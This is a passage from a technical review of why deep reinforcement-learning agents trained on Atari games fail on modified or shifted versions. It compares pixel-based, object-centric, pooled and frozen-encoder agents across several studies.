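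In StarGunner, a shooting game, stopping one type of enemy from moving raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 but lowered PPO's from 29,288 to 4,244.

### New colours and small shifts

Changing colours is the most direct test for superficial features. In Boxing, all six methods scored between 77 and 99 in the normal game. When the player was red, the methods scored between −7 and −1, slightly worse than random play. The networks receive greyscale images, so only the player's brightness changed in their input. In Breakout, painting the ball and paddle red reduced PPO's score from 391 to 4 and IMPALA's from 303 to 76.

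Painting all the bricks red had little effect on DQN or PPO, which scored slightly higher than before. Beylier and colleagues had found that recolouring bricks could make DQN agents lose nearly all their reward at some stages of training. The effect may depend on the new colour, the stage of training and the particular agent, so an agent that tolerates one recolouring may not tolerate others.

When HackAtari made the enemies in Amidar look like pigs, PPO's score went from 1,052 to 1,313 and IMPALA's from 1,215 to 1,122. When it changed the player into a paint roller, the scores fell to 271 and 205. These agents evidently depend much more on the player's appearance than on the enemies'. They may have memorised the enemies' paths, as the Toybox experiments suggested for a similar agent, or their filters may respond to both kinds of enemy. DQN lost almost half its score when the enemies changed,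 so the pattern doesn't hold for every method.

The shields in Space Invaders test the encoder differently from the still opponent in Pong. Shrinking the screen turns a one-pixel shift into a shift of about half a pixel. A shift this small changes the values of the last convolutional features, whereas a shift of 8 pixels only moves them to the next cell. The dense layers therefore receive altered features, not just familiar ones in a new combination.

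With a shift of one pixel, DQN's average fell from 4,173 to 1,314, while PPO's rose slightly from 1,406 to 1,533. DQN's scores in the normal game varied widely (95% confidence interval 2,305 to 7,020), so the size of this drop is uncertain, but its drop to 475 after a three-pixel shift is clear. PPO was also trained on pixels and tolerated such shifts, so convolutional features don't necessarily fail under them.

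### How good is the comparison with people?

The researchers recruited players online and assigned each one a game. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes that counted, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They could earn a bonus for good scores. The paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 is probably correct.

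On average, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze. These two changes are not simplifications by the researchers' definition. Even so, the agents did far worse than people in the modified Bank Heist, where people averaged 242 points and all five methods tested on it scored zero.

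The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and no control group played the original a third time. They also got a hint that the agents didn't, because the page that introduced the game described the change, at least in the Freeway example, where it reads "All cars are stopped." Some of the averages are imprecise because each game had eight or nine players, and in Pong the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap.

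People also had more room to improve. Blüml and colleagues measure the change in performance as

$$PC = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the scores before and after the change, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of random play. In Pong, people went from losing by 15.2 points to losing by 12.2, and random play loses by 20.6. This improvement of three points counts as 55%, because people started only 5.4 points above random play. IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is also three points but counts as a loss of only 10%. DQN's fall from 19 to −15 counts as a loss of 86%, although it ended up roughly as good as people were in the normal game.

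The human scores still serve their main purpose, which is to check that the variations are playable and not much harder. Even without a precise comparison, there is a strong case that stopping the cars or ice floes doesn't make a game much harder. But the data don't show that people generally play better than agents. In Space Invaders with the shields moved three pixels, DQN still outscored people, 475 to 287.

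### Agents without convolutional layers fail too

If shallow convolutional features were the main cause of these failures, agents without such features should cope much better. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of object-centric agent, all trained with PPO. Some received images that mark where the objects are and leave out other detail. Others received lists of objects and had no convolutional layers.

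These agents coped well with changes of colour. In Boxing, an agent that received plain masks of the objects scored 96 whether or not the player was red. This robustness is partly built in, because the software that finds the objects hides the new colour from the agent. But the result does show that the problem lies in recognising the player from raw pixels, since an agent that doesn't have to do this boxes equally well after the colour change.

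Some changes to the gameplay sharply lowered the scores of all six object-centric agents. In Frostbite, they scored between 265 and 2,821 in the normal game, but none scored more than 70 when the ice floes stood still. In Ms. Pac-Man, they all scored at least 3,620 in the original maze, but none scored more than 548 in the new one. The agents based on decision trees did best overall, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games, but they also failed in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man.

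So an agent can fail on an easier game even if it receives the correct position of every object. This makes failure on a changed game weaker evidence of poor convolutional features, though a pixel-based agent may have poor features as well as a poor way of choosing actions. Image processing is a plausible cause of failure when colours change, but when gameplay changes, the way the agent chooses its actions is enough on its own to cause failure.

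In Pong, two agents that received masked images won by 12 points against the motionless opponent, compared with 18 and 19 in the normal game. Their input included the opponent, so they could have learned the shortcut. The masks may have made the ball easier to detect and therefore a more attractive cue. Their shorter training, 40 million frames instead of 200 million, may also have made a difference.

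In an earlier test, Delfosse and colleagues removed the ready-made relations between objects from their object-centric agents' inputs, leaving only the properties of single objects. Networks did noticeably worse in only one of nine games, while decision trees did worse in six. The researchers' explanation is that a network, unlike a tree, can recompute a distance from two positions. This suggests that a small dense network can learn useful relations if it receives clean positions. But since the test used the normal games, a network may also have found some other way to score well.

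### Shortcut, overfitting or missing reward?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning". Their experiments show that the agents don't adapt, but a lower score can have at least three causes, and reliance on a shortcut is only one of them.

A shortcut is a specific cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason that action is right. The evidence for a shortcut in Pong is good because the decision tree identified the cue, removing or freezing it caused failure, and an agent that never received it played well. Nobody has identified a comparable cue for stopped cars in Freeway.

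Another possible cause is that the agent never had to learn what to do in such states. An agent that has only seen moving cars may respond arbitrarily to still ones, even if it relied on all the right objects during training. Even the first layer's features can encode motion, so a still car may also produce different features. This is overfitting to the training trajectories, but it needn't involve a misleading cue.

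An experimenter could test the two explanations by moving the cue. This should change the agent's behaviour in a predictable direction if the agent follows a shortcut, but not if its output is merely arbitrary on unfamiliar screens. The remedy also depends on the explanation. Breaking the link between the cue and the right action during training would remove a shortcut, whereas an agent that lacks experience needs to train on more varied states in general.

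Kangaroo is an example of the third cause. The player, a mother kangaroo, is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys earns more points. Agents therefore tend to stay at the bottom and punch. When the monkeys are removed, punching earns nothing, and PPO's score falls from 13,525 to 0. The agent may detect the monkeys and its own position perfectly well. When Delfosse and colleagues also rewarded their object-centric agents for moving towards the child, the agents completed the level. The original failure was therefore largely due to the reward and provides little evidence about visual features.

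### Why IMPALA held up better

IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average across the variations, and in Freeway, Pong and Space Invaders it kept most of its performance or improved. Blüml and colleagues suggest that this is due to its training method, though they don't test the method's components separately. The method collects experience from many copies of the game, corrects for some of it coming from slightly older versions of the agent, and updates the agent more smoothly.

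The network may also have helped. IMPALA agents use the deeper Impala encoder, whose receptive field is wide enough to combine the ball and both paddles before the dense layers. If that is what helped, the encoder matters a great deal for relations between distant objects.

The paper contradicts itself about PPO's network. The main text states that every method except IMPALA used the standard network, but the appendix describes PPO's encoder as "IMPALA-style". If the appendix is right, PPO agents with an encoder similar to IMPALA's lost to the still opponent by 15 points, so the encoder can't be the whole explanation. Training both methods with both encoders would separate the effect of the encoder from that of the training method.

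IMPALA's weaker play in the normal game of Pong doesn't explain its robustness, because C51 was weaker still, winning the normal game by only 5 points, and it collapsed in the simplified one. IMPALA also wasn't robust in general. It scored nothing in Frostbite when the floes were still, and it lost to its opponent in Boxing after the change of colour.

### Rebuilding the games in JAXtari

Experimenters who alter a game by editing the console's working memory can change only what is stored there. HackAtari, for example, can remove Kangaroo's monkeys but can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't in that memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites more than 45 games in JAX, a software library for fast numerical computing, so researchers can change the rules, rewards and graphics directly in the code.

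They trained PPO agents with the standard network on 15 of these games and tested them on modified versions without further training. The agents did worse on most of the modifications, including some that made the game easier and some that only replaced the objects' images. These results extend the earlier findings to more kinds of change, but they are not a strict replication, because the agents trained for 10 million steps (about 40 million frames) and without sticky actions.

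The rebuilt games are close to the originals, but timing and rare events can differ slightly. Delfosse and colleagues note that these differences prevent agents from transferring directly between independently written versions of a game. They also warn that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a lower score ambiguous. They recommend separate reporting for changes to appearance, movement and reward, and for simplified and harder versions. This separation is necessary for cases such as Kangaroo without monkeys.

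JAXtari may help answer the question about convolutional features mainly through its speed. With it, a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor. This makes it practical to train a fresh agent on each modification, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar, and compare it with an agent whose encoder stays frozen while its dense layers learn the modified game. Neither HackAtari's results nor the first ones from JAXtari include this comparison, so they describe the whole agent's behavior without showing how much of the fault lies in its convolutional layers.

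## Shifting the whole screen: fixed positions or relations between objects

Stopping the cars in Freeway or freezing Pong's opponent puts an agent in situations it never met in training, so a failure there can have several causes. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead moved everything on the screen by the same amount, which preserves every relation between objects. The ball stays equally far from the paddle, and the right move doesn't change. An agent that chooses moves by how objects relate should play as well as before, while one that relies on fixed positions should fail.

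### Moving everything together

Many Atari games have an empty border around the playing field. The researchers trimmed a random part of it, which shifted the picture within the frame without cutting off any of the game. For object-centric agents, they added the same offset to every coordinate. The paper doesn't report how far the picture moved. Three of the 13 games fill the frame, so the test covered the other ten.

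All five agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with sticky actions. One agent received pixels and had convolutional layers. The other four received a list of objects from the console's memory. Two of these used a plain dense network, and two used a transformer, in which every item in a list draws on information from every other item. Within each pair, one agent received absolute screen coordinates and the other coordinates relative to the player.

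The measure is the share of performance that an agent keeps:

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\text{min}}}{r_{\text{org}} - r_{\text{min}}}$$

where $r_{\text{org}}$ and $r_{\text{var}}$ are the scores in the original and changed games and $r_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest possible score. The table gives the loss, $1 - \varrho$, averaged over the middle half of the results. The middle column is for a test that shuffles the order of the object list, and the last is for changes to the games themselves.

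| Agent | Screen shifted | List shuffled | Game changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, convolutional | 88% | – | 7% |
| Dense, absolute coordinates | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Dense, relative coordinates | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 1% | about 0% | 4% |

The pixel agent went from winning Pong by 17 points to losing by 19. Its score fell from 205 to 9 in Breakout and from 3,907 to 474 in Ms. Pac-Man. The shift hurt it least in Tennis, where it was already losing and went only from −6 to −8, and in Gopher, where it kept about two thirds of its score.

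The near-zero losses with relative coordinates were certain in advance, because a common shift cancels out when one position is subtracted from another. Only the results for the other three agents are informative, and they show that the rules these agents learned depend on absolute position. The networks may still contain information about relations, since an agent could represent a relation and combine it with fixed positions when it picks a move. Training also never rewarded these agents for coping with a shifted picture, because the picture never moved.

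### An 8-pixel shift and a 3-pixel shift

The pixel agent collapses even though convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere on the screen, and the explanation depends on the size of the shift. Derstroff and colleagues describe the agent's network only as a CNN, but their training code follows CleanRL, an open-source collection that usually uses the standard Atari network with three convolutional layers.

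In that network, shifting the shrunken screen 8 pixels to the right shifts the last feature map one cell to the right and leaves its values unchanged, except at the edge.

The dense layer then multiplies these features by different weights. Suppose one feature detects the player and has the value 1 in row 4, column 3. After the shift, the encoder still detects the player, but the 1 is now in column 4. If a dense unit that favours going left has a weight of 0.9 for this feature in column 3 and −0.2 in column 4, the feature's contribution to that unit changes from 0.9 to −0.2.

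The architecture doesn't make this failure inevitable. A dense unit can subtract the paddle's row from the ball's, which gives 2 − 5 = −3 before everything moves down a row and 3 − 6 = −3 afterwards. An agent that relied on such units would keep playing well after an 8-pixel shift, so a collapse in performance would mean that training had produced something more like a list of positions.

A 3-pixel shift also changes the feature values. For example, in a single row of pixels, a first-layer filter with the weights (0, 0, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0, 0) responds to a bright spot two pixels wide. The layer applies the filter at every fourth pixel.

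| Shift | Ball covers pixels | Stop at 8 | Stop at 12 | Stop at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 and 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 pixels | 19 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 pixels | 14 and 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the 3-pixel shift, the ball falls between the stops that suit this filter, so the filter misses it. A real encoder has 32 filters in its first layer, and a moving ball passes through every alignment during training, so other filters probably detect it. Scenery such as the walls of a maze, however, always has the same alignment with the stops, so training may never have required filters that recognise it in any other. Trumpp and colleagues make the general point in their work on Impoola that, because of the stride, convolutional features don't simply move with the image.

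Only one shift in 64 leaves the feature values intact, because the shift must be a multiple of 8 pixels in both directions. The share is even smaller if the researchers moved the picture before shrinking it. One cell then corresponds to 20 game pixels vertically but 15.2 horizontally, so no sideways shift by whole game pixels matches a cell exactly. Most shifts in the test therefore probably altered the features as well as moving them.

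The dense layers cause all of the drop in performance for an 8-pixel shift. The encoder also contributes for a 3-pixel shift, and the single figure of 88% doesn't separate the two effects. But the object-centric agents that used absolute coordinates still lost 44% and 50% without any convolutional layers, so reliance on position in the later layers is evidently enough to cause a large drop.

The effect may be even larger in the pixel agent. Changing a coordinate from 100 to 105 alters the input only slightly, whereas a feature that moves to the next cell is multiplied by a different weight, which was trained separately. The dense layers are therefore the more likely main cause, with the encoder's alignment making the problem worse. Shifting the shrunken screen by exactly 8 pixels and then by 3 would measure how much each contributes, as would retraining the dense layers on shifted screens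 with the encoder frozen.

### Averaging each feature map

If separate weights for every cell are the problem, removing them should make an agent less sensitive to shifts. Global average pooling does this by reducing each feature map to its mean:

$$g_c = \frac{F_{c,1} + F_{c,2} + \dots + F_{c,N}}{N}$$

where $F_{c,k}$ is the value of channel $c$ in cell $k$ and $N$ is the number of cells. Moving a feature to another cell leaves the mean unchanged. In the standard network, the dense layer would receive 64 numbers instead of 3,136, and a layer of 512 units would need about 33,000 weights instead of 1.6 million.

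Trumpp and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on the deeper Impala encoder. In the Procgen game Bigfish, they moved the player and the other characters together against a still background and recorded how much the agent's action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed a lot with the usual connection but stayed fairly stable with pooling. An intermediate version, which averages each map down to a 2×2 grid, was more sensitive than full pooling.

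The largest pooled network also scored 17% higher than the largest ordinary one across Procgen's unseen levels, with 35% fewer weights. Both networks use the same convolutional design, so this supports the view that much of the dependence on position comes from the connection to the dense layers.

Sokar and Castro, in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that pooling raised scores on Atari and Procgen, but they describe no test on shifted screens or unseen levels. Their results are therefore evidence about learning to play, not about generalisation. Their saliency maps show the pooled network responding to more relevant parts of the screen, but this is weak support because such maps have predicted behaviour poorly.

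Average pooling preserves the information that a ball and a paddle are somewhere on the screen, but not how far apart they are, unless a filter's window covered both. The Impala encoder has wide windows, so it can compute many relations before the averaging. The standard encoder can't, yet Sokar and Castro report gains from pooling with it too. Perhaps relations between nearby objects matter most in many games. Or perhaps some information about position survives pooling, because padding the edges of an image with zeros can let convolutional layers learn where things are.

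When the view follows the player, as in the Procgen games that gained least from pooling, the player is always in the same cell. Each cell's position is therefore already relative to the player, and the weight for the adjacent cell always applies to whatever is just beside the player.

### Coordinates relative to the player

Derstroff and colleagues do the same for lists of objects. They pick one object as the anchor, usually the player, and subtract its position and velocity from those of every object:

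$$\Delta p^i = p^i - p^{\psi}, \qquad \Delta v^i = v^i - v^{\psi}$$

where $p^i$ and $v^i$ belong to object $i$ and $p^{\psi}$ and $v^{\psi}$ to the anchor. In Asterix, the player runs along horizontal lanes and collects objects such as cauldrons. With positions written as (row, column), a player at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5) give the relative position (0, 5). So do a player at (3, 4) and a cauldron at (3, 9). With absolute coordinates an agent has to learn "go right" for each lane, and with relative ones it learns it once.

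Subtracting one relative position from another still gives the distance between any two other objects. But the input loses the player's place on the screen, unless the list includes something that never moves.

To compare scores across games, the researchers use the human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human reference player:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{S_A - S_R}{|S_H - S_R|}$$

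where $S_A$, $S_R$ and $S_H$ are the scores of the agent, random play and the human. Relative coordinates raised the transformer from 0.54 to 1.10 and the dense network from 0.62 to 0.77. The pixel agent scored 0.69. With absolute coordinates, then, both object-centric agents did worse than the pixel agent, although they received the exact position of every object.

The aggregate makes the best agent, the transformer with relative coordinates, look stronger than it is. The pixel agent had a higher average in eight of the 13 games, including Ms. Pac-Man (3,907 against 2,449). The transformer was ahead in four, with its largest lead in Asterix (213,542 against 2,800). It beat the other transformer more consistently, with a higher average in 11 games, though the difference was tiny in three of them. One exception was Pong, where the researchers suspect that the agent needs to know where it is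 on the screen.

Relative coordinates didn't help the dense networks when the researchers shuffled the list of objects. A dense layer has separate weights for each slot in the list, just as it has for each cell of a feature map, so a ghost that moves from the third slot to the fifth is multiplied by the wrong weights. The transformer uses the same weights for every slot.

### The anchor decides which relations the agent gets

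The researchers studied the choice of anchor in Tag, a simple game of their own in which the player chases a moving target among distractors. Their objects also have a heading, so the relative coordinates account for rotation too. The transformer made these numbers of catches in 500 steps:

| Coordinates | Catches |
|---|---|
| Relative to the player | 22.4 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 1.4 |
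| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 |
| Absolute | 1.8 |

If the whole scene shifts, the landmark moves with it, so the input to an agent anchored to the landmark stays the same. Such an agent would pass the translation test perfectly, yet it hardly ever catches the target. Passing the test therefore does not prove that an agent has learned the relations it needs.

The good results also depend partly on human knowledge. The researchers chose the anchors by hand, which told the agent which relations to start from. In simulated table football the anchor was the ball, and the transformer with relative coordinates conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals to the one with absolute coordinates. The method also relies on perfect object detection, whereas a pixel agent has to learn to detect objects.

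### Earlier attempts to build relations in

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, build relations between objects into an agent's model of the game. Their system receives a list of small object parts and learns rules, called schemas, that predict what happens to a part from the parts around it. For example, a rule might predict that a ball moving down with a paddle directly below it will move up next. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, and any one of several rules can produce the same effect. The rules apply anywhere on the screen because they refer to neighbouring parts, not screen positions. To play, the system works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it.

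They tested it on their own version of Breakout and compared it with A3C, an actor-critic method that used a convolutional network. Neither system trained on the altered games.

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
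| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 in the normal game, so raising the paddle did not lower its score. Labeling each pixel with the object it belonged to helped A3C with the raised paddle and the three balls, but not in the other two games. Information about where the objects were wasn't enough, as with absolute coordinates in Atari.

However, it is unclear how much A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues give no A3C score for the normal game. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at Atari speed, and its scores varied widely. The Schema Network needs a vision system to supply the objects, and the tested version assumes a game without randomness.

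*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) kept the convolutional layers and changed what follows them. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the network as convolutional and dense layers with a relational module that uses self-attention, the central mechanism of a transformer. Self-attention compares every entity in a scene with every other, using the same weights for all pairs, so it can relate objects at any distance from each other.

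In Box-World, a navigation and planning task, this agent generalised better than the baselines to scenes more complex than those in training. It also beat human grandmasters in four of six small games based on StarCraft II.

The Atari results suggest a limit to this approach. The transformer with absolute coordinates also used self-attention, but still lost half its performance when the screen shifted. Self-attention makes it easy for a network to compare two objects, but doesn't force it to use the distance between them. The two findings are compatible because the Box-World experiments tested more complex scenes, not shifted ones.

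### Why the pixel agent lost only 7% on changed games

On altered versions of ten games from the HackAtari collection, the pixel agent lost just 7%, about as little as the agents with relative coordinates. This seems to contradict Blüml and colleagues, who had found large losses for PPO and every other method in 2025. The two studies share four changes:

| Change | PPO, 2025 | PPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
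| Amidar: enemies look like pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing: players swap positions | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stay still | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: second-level maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

The 2026 agents trained for a fifth as long, and the studies average scores differently, but the results agree in three of the four games. The pixel agent's performance still collapsed in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man.

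The 7% figure doesn't reflect these collapses because it averages only the middle half of the results. A plain average of the ten games' published scores gives a loss of about 18%, taking the lowest possible score as −100 in Boxing, −21 in Pong and 0 in the other games.

The newer study's baseline also makes the agents look better. It subtracts the lowest possible score, whereas Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play. When the screen shifted in Boxing, the pixel agent's score fell from 92 to 11. The newer study counts this as the agent keeping 58% of its performance, although random play scores about 1.

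The choice of changes explains much of the rest. The newer set omits several of the most damaging changes from 2025, such as a red player in Boxing. Some of the newer changes are mild, such as starting the player in a different place in Kangaroo or removing one shield in Space Invaders.

In Pong with the opponent hidden, the pixel agent still won by 17 points, while both agents with absolute coordinates lost by 19 or more. Delfosse and colleagues had found that the same kind of change reduced a pixel-based PPO agent to about the level of random play. Either the newer pixel agent never learned to follow the opponent's paddle, or the change didn't remove the paddle from its image. The newer paper doesn't discuss the difference.

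Even on the plain average, the pixel agent lost far less on the changed games than on the shifted screens, where the same calculation gives a loss of about 70% (with a lowest score of −24 in Tennis). We would expect this from an agent that relies on fixed positions. Removing a shield or redrawing the enemies leaves most of the screen where it was, so most features still reach the dense weights that training matched to them, whereas a shift moves every feature.

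## Agents whose convolutional filters are never trained

In several of the cases so far, the dense layers looked like a more probable source of failure than the convolutional ones. This raises the question of how much the convolutional layers have to learn before an agent can score well. In the July 2026 study that used the standard encoder with small dense layers, Norton kept the convolutional filters at their random initial weights and used PPO to train only the two dense layers of 64 units and the outputs.

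### Pong and Breakout through random filters

A random filter still carries information, because almost any change in the pixels under it changes its weighted sum. When a ball enters a patch of the screen, the outputs of some filters change at that position, which shows roughly where the ball is. The dense layers then have to learn which of these arbitrary responses matter for the score.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, five agents with frozen random filters finished between +16 and +20, while agents with trained filters reached +20.7. The agents with frozen filters took much longer to learn, needing 45 to 125 million decisions before their average score rose to zero, while the others needed fewer than 5 million. At four frames per decision, that is 34 to 96 days of play compared with less than four days.

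In Breakout, three agents with frozen filters scored 221, 303 and 351 after training for 400, 853 and 777 million decisions, respectively. An agent with trained filters scored 388, but it had trained for 2,000 million decisions, so the comparison is far from equal.

Many sets of random filters didn't work. In a second implementation of PPO, agents learned Pong to any degree with only 4 of 16 sets, and none of the five agents whose scores Norton lists won on average. Changing the starting weights of the output layer let agents learn with 4 of 15 sets, none of which had worked before the change. The same filters could therefore fail with some starting weights in the later layers and work with others, so when an agent with frozen filters fails, the filters don't necessarily lack the information it needs.

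### When the game repeats a move

The Breakout agents had trained without sticky actions. Norton then tested them with sticky actions at the usual setting.

| Agent | Normal game | Sticky actions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters, 400M decisions | 221 | 130 | 41% |
| Random filters, 777M decisions | 351 | 26 | 93% |
| Random filters, 853M decisions | 303 | 26 | 91% |
| Trained filters, 2,000M decisions | 388 | 298 | 23% |

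The last agent had trained with sticky actions, so its smaller loss is weak evidence about the value of trained filters. The agents in the first three rows are more informative because their encoders had learned nothing from the game and so couldn't be overfitted to it. These agents' dependence on undisturbed play must have developed in the dense layers. Trained filters may overfit as well, but an agent can evidently overfit severely to its training trajectories even if its filters don't.

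The random filters may also have contributed by making the ball hard to follow. Frozen agents trained on Breakout with sticky actions from the start stayed at about 3 points. Phasing the sticky actions in as the score improved helped, but the three agents trained this way reached only 49, 53 and 63 points after 1.4 to 2.9 billion decisions. The scores of 221 to 351 are therefore probably due in part to the deterministic game, in which an agent can settle into a course of play and repeat it. In Pong, however, one frozen agent trained with sticky actions throughout reached +17.8, so it must have been reacting to something on the screen, whether the ball or the opponent's paddle.

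### The number of live units

A unit in the dense layers outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative on every screen, the unit always outputs zero and receives no training signal, so it stays that way. Such units are called dead, and all others are called live.

In July, Norton found that with random filters, 1 to 11 of the 64 units in the first dense layer were live in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. With trained filters, most of the units were live in all three games. Norton concluded that the number of live units with random filters tracks the complexity of the game. If so, counting them would be a useful way to estimate how many independent quantities an agent's policy uses, and so how much the agent has learned about its game.

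Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, a paper from November, withdrew this conclusion. The number of live units depends strongly on the offset, which is how far the encoder's average output lies from zero compared with how much the output varies:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \text{mean}(F) \rVert}{\sqrt{\text{total variance of } F}}$$

where $F$ is the table of encoder outputs, with one row per screen. Suppose there are only two features, with averages of 6 and 8 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The offset is 10/0.5 = 20. A dense unit that starts with weights of −1 and 0.5 has an average sum of −6 + 4 = −2. If the features vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.36, so it is practically never positive and the unit is dead from the start. If we subtract the averages from the features, the sum varies around zero and the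 unit is active on about half the screens.

Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, and a random encoder passes this on as a constant offset. The typical offset was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. Pong, with the largest offset, also had the fewest live units. To test whether the offset was responsible, Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen and trained the same six networks again. The table gives the range over the six networks. The Breakout score is averaged over the whole training run of 50 million decisions, so it is lower than the final scores above.

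| Filters and screens | Pong: decisions to reach 18 | Pong: live units | Breakout: average score | Breakout: live units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, normal screens | Not reached in 50M | 3–6 | 15–27 | 9–26 |
| Random, average subtracted | 3.3–4.6M | 59–63 | 21–24 | 30–37 |
| Trained, normal screens | 2.8–4.6M | 63–64 | 219–241 | 43–55 |
| Trained, average subtracted | 1.7–2.3M | 64 | 226–254 | 42–53 |

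The first two rows used the same game and filters, yet the number of live units in Pong rose from at most 6 to at least 59, so this number can't be a measure of how complex Pong is. Adding a fixed vector to the encoder's output, which doesn't change the screens, had a similar effect. When the vector lowered the offset, 56 to 63 units were live, and when it raised the offset, only 2 or 3 were.

With the average screen subtracted, agents with random filters learned Pong about as fast as agents with trained filters did on normal screens. Their slowness on normal screens was therefore mostly due to the form in which the features reached the dense layer, not to missing information. Training lowered the encoders' offset in Pong from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4. Part of what training does to the filters in Pong may be just this recentring, which has nothing to do with recognising balls or paddles.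 Training probably does more than that, since agents with trained filters still learned 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as agents with random ones when both received the altered screens.

In Breakout, agents with random filters stayed about 200 points behind agents with trained ones. Subtracting the average screen left an offset of 2.9 to 4.2 in Breakout, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 in Pong, so we can't tell whether the remaining offset or some other weakness of random filters caused the lower scores.

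All of these results come from one author and cover four games in July and three in November. Most settings have only one run per encoder. When Norton repeated runs in Pong, the number of decisions needed to reach a score of 18 varied by a factor of up to 1.8 between identical set-ups, so "about as fast" is approximate. Lowering the offset also changed the overall size of the dense layer's inputs, and the experiments with agents don't separate the effects of these two changes.

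### Filters trained without rewards

An encoder can also learn from the screens alone. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained encoders on play from partly trained agents, without using rewards or actions. The encoder learned to match each screen with the one that came shortly after it, chosen from a batch of candidates. The researchers first shifted both images at random by a few pixels. After this training, they froze the encoder and trained a PPO agent on top of it, with sticky actions.

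In Breakout and Gravitar, these agents did as well as agents that trained every layer on the score. But Norton notes that frozen random encoders did much worse than trained ones in the four Atari games that the researchers compared. So in a game like Breakout, the filters seem to need some training, though not necessarily on the score. Learning which screens follow each other is enough, perhaps because the encoder has to register moving objects to do it.

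The result depends on the encoder's training data. When Stooke and colleagues trained the encoder alongside the agent, on the agent's own recent play, the method kept up with ordinary training in five of eight games but fell behind in Breakout and Space Invaders. The frozen encoders had the advantage of being trained on competent play from the start. A single encoder trained on all eight games together gave mixed results, which suggests that only some of the useful features are shared across games.

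### Hand-built features and a linear learner

Another way to find out what a high score requires is to write the features by hand. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, did this for 49 games. ("Shallow" in their title means without a deep network and doesn't refer to superficial features.) Their agent computes a Q-value as a weighted sum:

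$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_{a,i}\, \phi_i(s)$$

where $\phi_i(s)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present on the screen and 0 if it isn't, and $\theta_{a,i}$ is the weight of that feature for action $a$. The agent learns only the weights. It can't build new features out of old ones, so any relation it uses has to be in the list already.

The basic features record which of 128 colours appear in each tile of a 16×14 grid over the screen. Additional features record pairs of colours at a given offset, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. Each of these features is present if its pair occurs anywhere on the screen, so it represents a relation between objects to the extent that colours identify them. The offsets can span the whole screen, whereas the standard encoder's windows are 36 pixels wide.

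An older set of features also contained pairs of colours, but tied each pair to fixed places on the screen. A linear agent using those features lost Pong by 19 points on average, but won by 4.9 with the position-free pairs and the same number of training games. The new features also beat all four older sets in 41 of 53 games. These results are good evidence that relations help a learner that can't compute them itself.

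Two further changes brought the agent closer to DQN. The first added pairs across time, which link a colour on the screen five frames ago to a colour on the current screen and so capture movement. The second replaced single pixels with blobs, patches of one colour that roughly correspond to objects. This last version has about 115 million possible features, though most never occur. The table shows average scores after 200 million frames of training.

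| Agent | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colour pairs | 10.9 | 7.1 | 505 | 4,403 |
| Linear, pairs across time added | 18.9 | 15.0 | 583 | 5,544 |
| Linear, blobs in place of pixels | 20.1 | 46.7 | 723 | 4,626 |
| DQN | 18.9 | 401.2 | 1,976 | 2,311 |

Liang and colleagues trained the blob agent 24 times per game, and its middle-scoring run beat DQN in 21 of the 49 games. The comparison is rough, because the published DQN results come from a single run per game and use the best weights found during that run. DQN was well ahead in Breakout and in many shooting games. Liang and colleagues suggest that information about pairs of objects is not enough when an agent needs to view the whole screen, for example to see the pattern of bricks in Breakout.

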